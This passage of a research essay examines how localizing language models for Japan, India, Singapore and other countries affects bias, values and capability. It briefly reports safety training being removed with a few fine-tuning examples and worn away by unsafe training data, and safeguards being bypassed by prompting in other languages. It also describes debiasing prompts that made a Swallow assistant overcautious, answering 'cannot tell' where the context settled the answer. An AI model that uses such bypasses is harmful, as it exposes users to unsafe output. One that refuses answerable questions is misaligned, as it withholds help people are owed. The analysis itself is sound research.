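In one pair of questions, Sato and Suzuki are a couple, one man and one woman, and the model must say which is the woman. One version adds that Suzuki hit Sato. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and choosing Sato reflects a stereotype. The other version adds that Sato celebrated *Shichi-go-san*, a children's festival, at ages three and seven. Girls celebrate at those ages and boys at five, so Sato is the woman.

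The researchers gave ten models four prompts meant to reduce bias. When bias fell, accuracy on the cultural questions usually fell too, by as much as 75% of its original value. Across all combinations of model and prompt, the changes in bias and cultural accuracy had a correlation of 0.61. The correlation between changes in bias and changes in scores on a test of general common sense was only 0.03.

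An earlier version of the study, written in Japanese, helps explain the loss. It reports how often the 70B Swallow assistant answered "cannot tell" or an equivalent. That answer is correct for all of the bias questions but only about 2% of the cultural ones.

| Prompt | Bias questions | Cultural questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.7 | 23.6 |
| Warns against prejudice | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| Asks for a reason for each option | 56.7 | 35.8 |
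| Asks for the stereotyped option first | 91.3 | 68.8 |
| Asks for a second answer without bias | 84.3 | 67.4 |

The two strongest prompts made the model decline to answer both kinds of question. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model can't have lost its knowledge of *Shichi-go-san*. It became too cautious to use that knowledge. The test of general common sense has no "cannot tell" option, so it could not have shown whether the model was overcautious there too.

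Yamamoto and colleagues also trained the same assistant with LoRA, a light form of training, on questions about bias concerning disability, nationality, appearance and religion. Both its bias and its cultural accuracy fell on SOBACO, which covers different subjects, so the side effect spread to new subjects along with the intended effect. The likely remedy is to include many examples in which the context does settle the answer, so that the model learns when to be cautious. Replaying English web pages would not teach it this.

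### Subtracting stereotypes from the weights

Shirafuji and colleagues studied another way to reduce bias, which uses the same arithmetic as a chat vector. They trained 13 models, from small versions of GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, on sentences that express American stereotypes. They then reversed the resulting change in the weights:

W_reversed = W_original − (W_biased − W_original)

Finally, they merged the reversed model with the original using seven methods, giving the reversed model a share of 10% to 50%. The next table shows accuracy on SuperGLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks, averaged over all the models. SLERP moves the weights along an arc between two models instead of a straight line, and TIES discards small changes and resolves conflicting ones.

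| Merging method | Share of reversed model | Cause and effect | Reading news passages | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 78.6 | 85.4 | 61.3 |
| Linear average | 10% | 77.7 | 85.4 | 60.8 |
| Linear average | 50% | 74.8 | 82.3 | 60.0 |
| SLERP | 10% | 76.6 | 84.8 | 60.8 |
| SLERP | 50% | 66.0 | 75.5 | 56.6 |
| TIES | 10% or 50% | 57.0 | 21.4 | 45.6 |

Shirafuji and colleagues conclude that stronger bias reduction comes with lower accuracy. The SLERP results support this, since a larger share of the reversed model lowered both bias and accuracy. They recommend a share of 20 to 30%, at which SLERP kept about as much accuracy as a linear average.

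The large losses with TIES and three other methods are less convincing evidence. TIES gave identical scores at 10% and 50%, and two of the others hardly varied. If removing bias had caused the damage, removing more should have made it worse, so the merging itself probably broke these models. On the cause-and-effect questions, which have two options, the TIES models scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the merged models also overcorrected and favoured the opposite of the stereotype.

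The method is also crude, because the reversed change includes whatever else the model learned from those sentences, including their style. An earlier study by Shirafuji and different colleagues found an average loss of only 3% on a related set of tasks, but more than 50% on the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

### When value training is cheap

Removing refusals usually causes little capability loss. A model that declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests has probably read about them in pretraining, so training only has to change whether it answers. Ten examples were enough to stop a Llama 2 assistant from refusing harmful requests, and about 40,000 prompts were enough to remove refusals on hundreds of political topics in R1 1776. A developer can't easily justify keeping such refusals on the grounds that removing them would make the model worse at mathematics. Reducing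 political slant may cause almost as little loss, judging by Namazu, but the evidence comes from one company's tests.

None of these projects tried to instill a moral outlook and measured the result, so the capability loss from doing so is still unknown. It could be small. A model that can explain an Indonesian family's expectations already has most of the necessary knowledge, but it has to learn when to start from those expectations. That should take thousands of examples rather than billions of tokens, though people would have to agree on the answers and write them well.

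A careless set of examples could still do damage. If every example about ageing parents ends with the child staying at home, the model might tell the woman in Surabaya to turn down the job in Rotterdam even if her father wants her to go and her brother has offered to look after him. Like the Swallow assistant that kept answering "cannot tell", it would have learned a rule that ignores the details. To avoid this, a developer needs examples in which the same values lead to different advice and, for a reasoning model, traces that explain the difference. Such data is more expensive to write, but using it need not weaken the model's coding or English. Whether the new outlook would also hold on unfamiliar topics and in other languages is a separate question.

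Changing a model's values takes more training when the model barely knows the language or the society. A model can't give good advice in Lao about a custom it has never read about, so the developer would first have to teach it the language and the custom. The model's English and coding might get worse during that stage, but because of the language training rather than the change in values. A country whose language the base model already handles well could skip that stage and change only the values.

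## Which base-model values survive localization?

A localization project that starts from a foreign developer's pretrained model skips that developer's post-training, so how much of the developer's outlook the localized model keeps depends partly on which stage of training introduced it.

### Leanings added in post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the source of geopolitical leanings in seven open models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They tested each model before and after its maker's post-training, using 79 short stories about disputes between two countries. In one story, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. For each story, the model chose which country acted more justifiably, and then which acted less justifiably. The countries were drawn from a set of eight, which made 28 pairs.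 The main results use the 31 stories for which models usually switched their answer when asked the opposite question.

The score is the natural logarithm of the odds that a model sides with China. Zero is neutral, and +1 means odds of 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. The table gives the scores of the four Chinese models in English. For the last column, each model explained its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing.

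| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained | Post-trained, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 7B (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| GLM 4 9B (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Yi 1.5 9B (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.38 |

Alibaba's post-training moved Qwen from near neutrality to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The three Western models all moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their maker's nationality. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight, so the pattern across companies is only suggestive, but the change in Qwen is far too large to be due to chance.

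The forced choice probably exaggerates how biased Qwen would seem in conversation. When Qwen explained itself before choosing, it chose China hardly more often than the other country. Under the same conditions, GLM chose the other country far more often than China.

Pretrained models may also have leanings that these questions don't reveal. Mistral's pretrained model assigned a combined probability of only 0.04% to the two permitted answers, so its score means little. Qwen's assigned them 99.8%, which makes that comparison much more reliable. The stories also leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese developers probably have the strongest preferences.

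The language of the prompt can hide or reveal a model's leaning. Mistral's post-trained model scored −1.46 for France when prompted in English and +0.45 in French, although in English it often avoided the permitted answers. When prompted in French, Qwen still favoured China, but its score fell to about +0.9. A ministry that tested a model only in English could misjudge the answers its citizens will get in their own language. Instructions only partly reduce a leaning. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its score on the "more justifiably" question fell from +3.09 to +1.37.

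These results favour starting from a pretrained model, as the Typhoon-S project and most of the Swallow models did. The British project and the Llama version of SEA-LION v3 started from finished assistants, so they began with whatever leanings the makers had added. A project that starts from a pretrained model can still bring back such leanings by training on foreign example answers or merging models.

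### Can further training wear them away?

Even a project that starts from a finished assistant might unintentionally remove some of the assistant's leanings. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that post-trained models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour under further training.

Their measure treats a language model as a program for compressing text. If the model gives a token probability *p*, storing that token takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit at 50% and two at 25%. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length. If the rate for a certain kind of text rises, the model has moved away from that text, in the sense that it now predicts it less well.

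Ji and colleagues derive a rule for what happens when a small amount of new data disturbs a model. The change in compression for each older dataset is inversely proportional to its size:

size of pretraining data × change on pretraining data ≈ size of post-training data × change on post-training data

SmolLM3, the small open model from the first section, was trained on about 300 times as many tokens before post-training as during it. By this rule, its post-training behaviour would deteriorate about 300 times as fast as its pretraining behaviour. But the derivation treats all the data as one dataset and ignores that post-training comes last.

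In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama models on example answers and saved three copies along the way. They then trained later copies on answers from earlier ones, and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one by only 0.0002. The lower loss could also mean that the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

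The other experiment is closer to a change of values. The researchers trained small Gemma and Llama 2 models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers became unsafe faster at first, and then their decline in safety levelled off. The same thing happened with positive and negative film reviews. The early decline was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama that had more pretraining.

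This is consistent with Bladon and Bent's result, which concerns the training stage at which a leaning enters, not how long it lasts. Together, the two studies predict that Qwen's preference for China would fade if a project trained the finished assistant on enough other text, because the pretrained model was close to neutral. SEA-LION's continued pretraining similarly destroyed most of the Llama assistant's ability to follow English instructions, which also came from post-training.

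Political leanings may be harder to remove than that. The unsafe answers in Ji and colleagues' experiment directly contradicted the earlier training, whereas a collection of Thai news and recipes does not contradict Alibaba's view of China. Even when Sakana AI trained Namazu specifically to reduce political slant, about two-thirds of the slant remained by the company's own test.

Later training could erode local values just as easily. If a ministry trains its model on 5,000 examples of family ethics and then on a million programming problems, the programming training could undo much of the ethics training. Doing the value training last, or including some of its examples in all later training, would be safer.

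### Language skill and everyday values

A model's views about family, work and religion may have a different origin from its views about states. The test outlined in the first section uses the language of the prompt to identify that origin. Answers typical of places where the language is spoken suggest that the views came from pretraining text, while typically American answers suggest that they came from post-training.

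*Multilingual != Multicultural* applied this test to three of Google's Gemma 2 models and three from OpenAI. Models tend to agree with whatever a direct question proposes, so the researchers asked each model to imagine the answers of ten random people, without naming a country. They compared the share of these imagined people in favour of each topic with results from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of moral, political and religious views.

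Five of the six models matched American opinion better than local opinion in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese, where local opinion meant that of Portugal and Brazil. Neither explanation fits all three languages.

Models with better language skills did not reliably match local values more closely either. The Gemma models with higher language scores were closer to local opinion in all four languages tested. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched local opinion less well.

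A model's consistency across repeated questions predicted its match with the survey better than its language skill did. A localized model could therefore appear to have become more Danish simply by answering more consistently, which complicates any before-and-after comparison. Even the best matches were weak, with correlations of around 0.4.

### Indian models before and after

The most direct evidence on localized models comes from India. Agarwal and colleagues compared four Indian models with the foreign models they were based on. To measure opinions, they used 94 Pew Research Center survey questions that Indians and Americans answer differently. A similarity score of 1 means that a model's probabilities exactly match the national distribution of answers. The last column shows accuracy on 29 questions about Indian etiquette when the prompt names only the country. Guessing would score 33%.

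| Foreign model and Indian version | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to American opinion | Indian etiquette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B, Sarvam-M | 0.33 to 0.44 | 0.43 to 0.55 | 61% to 35% |
| Llama 2 7B, Airavata | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.51 to 0.59 | 36% to 36% |
| Llama 2 7B, Gajendra | 0.47 to 0.61 | 0.51 to 0.61 | 36% to 37% |
| Gemma 7B, Aryabhatta | 0.23 to 0.59 | 0.34 to 0.57 | 48% to 38% |

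All four models moved closer to Indian opinion, by 0.11 to 0.36. They also moved closer to American opinion, so Agarwal and colleagues subtract one similarity from the other. By that measure, Sarvam-M leaned towards America slightly more than Mistral did, while the other three ended up about equally close to both countries.

A model can become more similar to both countries by spreading its answers more evenly. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 30% of Indians answered "very good" and 17% "very bad", compared with 4% and 63% of Americans. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. A model that gave that answer a probability of 100% would have a similarity of 0.19 to India and 0.54 to America (using base-2 logarithms). If it instead expressed no opinion, giving all five recorded responses equal probability, its similarity to India would rise to 0.86 and its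 similarity to America would stay at 0.54.

Airavata, Gajendra and Aryabhatta did little better than guessing on Indian etiquette, so they may often have failed to understand the questions. That may explain much of their apparent shift in values. A developer could check this by comparing the models' scores with those of a model that answers at random.

Sarvam-M's etiquette score was 26 points lower than Mistral's. The test had only 29 questions, and the gap is about twice the standard error if the two models' answers are treated as independent, so the loss is probably real but its size is uncertain. In one scenario, a guest passes the salt with her left hand. Mistral correctly answered that this is unacceptable in India, but Sarvam-M answered that it is fine. Even when the prompt spelled out the custom, Sarvam-M scored 64%, compared with Mistral's 78%.

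The comparison has another weakness. Agarwal and colleagues used the makers' post-trained models as the baseline, although Indian developers often started from the pretrained versions. The researchers argue that this is fair for cultural knowledge, because post-training adds little of it. It is less fair for values, because the "before" score may include leanings from post-training that the Indian model never inherited.

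Prompting the Indian models in Hindi moved their answers only slightly closer to those of Indians. On a map of national values based on ten World Values Survey questions, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any Indian model was when prompted in English. Sarvam-M was the closest Indian model, but Mistral was closer.

Agarwal and colleagues observed such defaults when they asked 115 Indians to write short essays, some with suggestions from Sarvam-M. When the subject was a favourite food or public figure, 92% of the model's first suggestions, such as pizza and Oprah Winfrey, were not Indian. One participant wrote about Indian Independence Day, and the model suggested a barbecue. Once the prompt mentioned that the user was Indian, every first suggestion was Indian, so the model evidently had the knowledge but did not use it by default. The experiment compared Sarvam-M with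 GPT-4o, not with Mistral, so it can't show whether localization had made the default suggestions more Indian.

### Does more local training bring more local values?

Sarvam-M had no continued pretraining, so it may have failed to move towards Indian opinion only because it was trained on too little Indian text. Krutrim-2, another model in the study, is some evidence against this explanation. Agarwal and colleagues believe that an Indian company pretrained it from scratch, yet its similarity was 0.35 to Indian opinion and 0.46 to American opinion, about the same gap as Sarvam-M's. But this is only one model, and the evidence is weaker still if most of its training text was English.

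Some evidence from Japan points the other way. In Jinnai's morality tests, Qwen3 Swallow 8B beat Alibaba's Qwen3 8B by 17.5 points on questions written in Japan, but by only 3 points on questions translated from English. The larger gain on the questions written in Japan suggests that the training taught the model something about Japanese norms as well as improving its Japanese. But these questions have right answers, so they don't measure the model's default values.

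Takase and Honda found that knowledge of Japan rises with the logarithm of the amount of Japanese training, but there is no comparable curve for values. The Indian and Japanese projects differ in their base models, data and tests, so their results can't be combined to produce one. The best way to get one would be to save copies of a single model after 10, 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens of local text and give each the same questions. *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024) provides 237 fill-in-the-blank items, based on the World Values Survey, for tracking a model's values during training. Giving each copy identical post-training would show whether any shift in values persists in the finished assistant.

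Moral training in one language can carry over to another. *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?* (2024) trained Swallow 7B and two models built in Japan on moral judgments in Japanese or English. Swallow did best on the English test after training on the Japanese judgments. The researchers suspect that its English pretraining and English example answers helped. If so, the English data that a project keeps to protect its model's skills may also help new values spread beyond the local language. These tests also measure whether a model gives the right answer, not how it behaves by default.

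### From survey answers to advice

A shift in a model's survey answers may not change the advice it gives. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected value surveys and answers to concrete dilemmas from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They used each person's survey to predict which of two values that person would put first in a particular dilemma. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

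One reason is that people's priorities change with the subject. Participants gave conformity more weight than independence on questions of law and justice (0.201 to 0.153), but much less on personal life choices (0.115 to 0.361). A single national score for conformity would be misleading on both subjects. Differences within a country, such as those between age groups or regions, were also almost as large as differences between countries, so a national average describes many citizens poorly.

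Yao and colleagues also asked language models, including regional ones, to answer as members of each community. This brought the models' answers closer to real opinion, but random subsets of participants still represented their community much better. In nearly every culture, the models' answers were closer to what people thought their community expected than to what those people valued themselves. The models also matched adults under 45 better than older people. Localization could therefore replace a model's foreign default values with a stereotype of the country's values.

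A model's survey score on family duty is weak evidence of whether it would tell the woman in Surabaya to take the job in Rotterdam. A better test would present her dilemma and many like it to the model before and after localization, in Indonesian and without naming a country. Comparing its answers with advice written by Indonesians of different ages and regions would show whether localization had moved the model closer to people's actual views.

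## Do developers limit value changes because of capability costs?

Test scores can't show why developers made their choices, so the evidence has to come from what developers have said about those choices and what they did when they had to trade skills against values. If fear of losing skills limits value changes, some developer should describe reducing a value change because mathematics or coding scores fell.

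No developer appears to have said publicly that it limited value changes because of capability costs. The lack of such statements is only weak evidence that none did, because companies seldom publish funding terms or abandoned training runs, and only a few projects have published useful records. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, counted 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户* (2026).

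### A value change with a limit on lost skills

Thomson Reuters' work on Snowdon comes closest to the claim that developers limit value changes because of capability loss. Chen and colleagues call preserving the model's skills the "binding constraint" on changing its values, and write that a change which reduced general competence would be "of no practical use to us".

They changed the values in two steps. First they compared Qwen's internal activity on prompts that drew slanted answers with its activity on neutral prompts, and edited the weights to suppress the difference. They made the edit where it would least disturb the model's other predictions. Then they used preference training, in which the preferred answers followed the Public AI Constitution, an openly published set of principles that anyone may modify. Of the settings they tried for this second step, they chose the one that changed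 the values most while keeping general capability at its original level.

That rule could have limited the value change, since it excludes any setting that moved the model's values further but reduced its skills. Chen and colleagues don't report whether they had to reject such a setting. The change they kept was still large, about 75 points on a 100-point scale for answers on contested geopolitical topics, and average capability stayed within a point of its starting level. Concern about skills seems to have affected their method more than the size of the change. A simpler version of the weight edit disturbed the model's general behaviour two to five times as much for the same reduction in slanted answers.

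They also tolerated some losses. The next table compares the large Snowdon model with its base model and with the Thomson model that had further training.

| Test | Qwen3.5 397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Adversarial safety testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Average of all tests except adversarial testing | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |

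Snowdon lost 17 points in adversarial testing and 24 in robustness, yet Chen and colleagues describe the realignment as a success. They did avoid a separate stage of training on example answers, because they had found that it made models forget quickly. But Thomson Reuters is a company, and its test of values concerned geopolitics, so this case may be a poor guide to how a ministry would approach family ethics.

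### The reasons national projects give

The British developer Drayson presents preserved skills as a main result of Jupiter-N. He doesn't explain why he used only 1,410 examples of British culture, fewer than the 2,000 that teach the model its name and origins. Before the main run, he tried different mixtures on a smaller model and tracked its scores for arithmetic and following instructions. He varied the replay and the Welsh text, but every mixture contained the cultural examples, so he had no measurement showing that more of them would damage the model. His final tests didn't cover British culture.

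AI Singapore openly sought to change models' values. Leslie Teo, who leads its AI products, told Context in 2024 that Western models had "a very particular West Coast American bias" and that his team wanted to rebalance it. When the team later adapted Llama, it merged in Meta's own assistant model and others to limit the loss of existing capabilities. Ng and colleagues chose these models for their licences, performance and suitability for merging. One merge slightly lowered the average score on Southeast Asian tests, which they considered acceptable in return for better conversation.

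This is the best evidence for an indirect form of the claim. A team that wanted to correct an American bias merged an American company's post-trained weights back into its model to recover skills. But Ng and colleagues discuss the merge only in terms of performance, so they may not have considered its effect on values. AI Singapore also had a linguistic reason for choosing Gemma as its base model. In Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, William Tjhi, AI Singapore's head of AI, explains that Gemma's way of splitting text into tokens suits the region's languages better.

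The Thai developers Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai attribute their light training to a shortage of computing power and expertise. They designed the Typhoon-S method for a national team with access to one machine with eight GPUs (the chips used to train models) for less than a week. They also wanted to preserve general skills, but their local targets were Thai law and knowledge.

The Swallow team accepted losses in English with its first models and chose their language mix by Japanese scores. In the model card for Llama 3 Swallow, the team warned that the models were at an early stage and that it had not tuned them to match human intent or safety considerations. Such warnings are common, so this one doesn't prove that the team had ignored values, but it suggests that they weren't a priority. For gpt-oss, the team set a stricter goal of adding Japanese knowledge without weakening dialogue,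 reasoning or English, but its stated goals still did not include changing values.

Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN commissioned an Arabic model, humain-m3, from MiniMax, the Chinese developer of its base model. In September 2026, GDN Online reported that the model had trained on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic, and that HUMAIN would release the weights only after safety training and alignment. Leaving alignment until after the Arabic training doesn't suggest that HUMAIN cares little about values, since later training can undo alignment.

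The table classifies the reasons given for how each project trained its model.

| Project | Main reason given | What the developers set out to change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Swallow (Japan) | better Japanese | language and knowledge |
| gpt-oss Swallow (Japan) | better Japanese with existing skills preserved | language and knowledge |
| SEA-LION v3 (Singapore) | better regional languages with less forgetting | language; Teo had also named American bias |
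| Typhoon-S (Thailand) | limited computing power and expertise | conversation, Thai law and knowledge |
| Jupiter-N (United Kingdom) | preserved skills; none for the number of cultural examples | Welsh, British norms, use of software tools |
| Shisa V2 (Japan) | newer base models already good at Japanese | language |
| Namazu (Japan) | an affordable model for Japanese business | language, refusals, political slant |
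| Snowdon (Thomson Reuters) | values changed with skills preserved | political slant |
| humain-m3 (Saudi Arabia) | none for the amount of training | language first, alignment later |

Preserved skills are a selling point, even when a developer changes a model's values. Sakana AI promises on its product page that Namazu keeps the capabilities of the best open models, though the company deliberately reduced the model's refusals and political slant. Sakana AI says it built Namazu for commercial reasons, because the strongest commercial models are expensive and companies worry about the quality of unmodified open models and how they would handle data.

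Some buyers may also care less about lost skills than developers assume. Pak-Sun Ting, whose company Votee AI trained a Cantonese model for around $250,000, told Gordon that governments don't need the most powerful models. If he is right, a national model could lose a few points in competition mathematics and still meet a government's needs.

### Other explanations

A team might leave values alone for at least six other reasons. Each predicts something that fear of lost skills does not.

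| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The team lacks computing power or data | Better-funded teams do more value training, even with the same skills at risk |
| Funders and leaderboards reward language scores | Teams start changing values once someone scores them on it |
| Nobody has specified the national values | Teams with a written standard go further than teams without one |
| Developers accept the defaults or prefer neutrality | Teams correct obvious slant and leave the rest, even if changing more would cost no skill |
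| Prompts and filters seem sufficient | Teams skip value training even when they know a way to do it without losing skills |
| Local text seems sufficient | Teams train heavily on local text but do no separate value training |

If developers limit value changes for fear of losing skills, teams should try value training, see a loss and then reduce the training. Teams that train from scratch should go further, since they have no inherited skills to protect. Drayson's experiments don't fit the first prediction. The second has mixed support. Krutrim-2, apparently trained from scratch in India, was still closer to American opinion than to Indian opinion. By contrast, HUMAIN built an earlier Arabic model, ALLAM 34B, from scratch and refined it with more than 600 experts and 250 evaluators. The company describes the model as deeply aligned with Islamic and Middle Eastern culture, but that is not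 a test result. A large budget and a clear idea of whose values the company wanted would explain HUMAIN's effort equally well.

A shortage of people to write and judge examples is a more plausible reason for shallow value training than a shortage of computing power, because changing values takes far less data than teaching a language. The Thai team lists limited human expertise among its constraints, and the Slovene developers found no suitable preference data in their language. Chen and colleagues estimate that the large Thomson model cost about $40 million to develop, including staff and outside experts, and that the final training run accounted for less than $450,000 of this. A small team could afford such a training run but not the whole development budget.

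Funders and leaderboards mostly reward high scores on language and general skills. HUMAIN launched humain-m3 with results from seven Arabic benchmarks of understanding and reasoning. In Japan, NEDO set ABEJA a target for its conversation score. Sakana AI and Thomson Reuters, by contrast, tested their models for political slant and reduced it. This fits the prediction, but both companies may have adopted such tests because they already wanted to change their models.

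A public team might avoid specifying a model's values for political reasons alone, whatever the effect on coding. Snowdon's developers had a written constitution to follow, but a project covering several countries would have trouble agreeing on one, and a government that wrote its own might face suspicion. When the news site Context asked about Suharto, Indonesia's former president, Llama 2 and GPT-4 mentioned his human rights record, while an early SEA-LION model dwelt mainly on his achievements. Critics quoted in the article feared that government-backed models would leave out dissent and promote a revised history.

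Developers who have changed models' political leanings, such as Sakana AI and Perplexity, have mostly aimed for neutrality, removing slant or evasion rather than adding a national outlook. The Swallow team added Meta's weights partly for their safety measures, so it found at least some foreign defaults useful. Not every team finds foreign defaults acceptable, though. Teo, for example, has complained about American bias.

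SEA-Guard is a separate model that screens for harmful content and can be used alongside the main one. Mark Pereira of AI Singapore, describing it to Thian in *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, said that some values in Southeast Asia differ from those of models built by large technology companies. *SEA-Guard* (2026) tests the filter on prompts that annotators wrote in the region's languages. The 12B version scored 91.0 out of 100 on F1, while Microsoft's Azure filter scored 27.9. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of warnings that were correct.

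Fear of lost skills could also lead a team to use filters, since they leave the main model untouched, so the team's reasons matter more than the choice. Pereira cited cultural differences and users who get around English safety training by asking in another language. He did not mention protecting mathematics or coding. A filter also can't do everything that value training can. It can block a harmful answer, but it won't make a model discuss who would look after the father in Surabaya before praising the job in Rotterdam.

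A prompt can influence that kind of advice. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes choosing, for each value, the method that uses the fewest resources and still works, which depends on how firmly the model holds that value. In its experiments, targeted prompts moved models' values in the intended directions. The paper favors prompts because training uses too much computing power, which would give developers who accept that argument a reason to avoid training even if it didn't reduce the model's skills.

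Many developers may expect a model to learn local values from local text. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a widespread assumption that domestic models capture a country's culture best. A team that held this assumption would see no need for separate value training. Chae and colleagues tested the assumption with questions from school, civil service and citizenship exams. GPT-4o beat the Korean model HyperClovaX by about 16 points on Korean questions and an early Typhoon model by about 27 on Thai ones. However, GPT-4o is a much stronger general model than the 8B Typhoon, and the questions test knowledge more than values. Chae and colleagues also found no documented safety measures for the first Typhoon model or for AI Sweden's Nordic model.

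### How well does the claim hold up?

Developers worry that their models will lose skills, and this has influenced their training data, their merges and, at Thomson Reuters, the method used to change values. The records don't show that it made any of them settle for a shallower value change. For Swallow and Typhoon-S, the simplest explanation is that the developers wanted to improve language and knowledge and had no plan to change values. SEA-LION is harder to judge, because AI Singapore did object to foreign values and later took steps to reduce forgetting, which may have restored those values.

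The claim that developers limit value changes because of capability costs is probably more plausible for recent projects than for early ones. Llama 2 was weak at coding, so a Japanese team adapting it had little coding ability to lose. A team that starts from gpt-oss or Qwen3 has much more to lose, and the Swallow Project changed its goals accordingly. A developer might now reject a value change after one bad coding score and never publish the result.

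Chen and colleagues have published a method that greatly reduced political slant with little loss of average capability. If fear of losing capability was the main obstacle to changing values, other developers should adopt this method or a similar one in future projects and change values further. If they know about it and still keep the default values, the obstacle is more likely to be a lack of money, mandate or interest.
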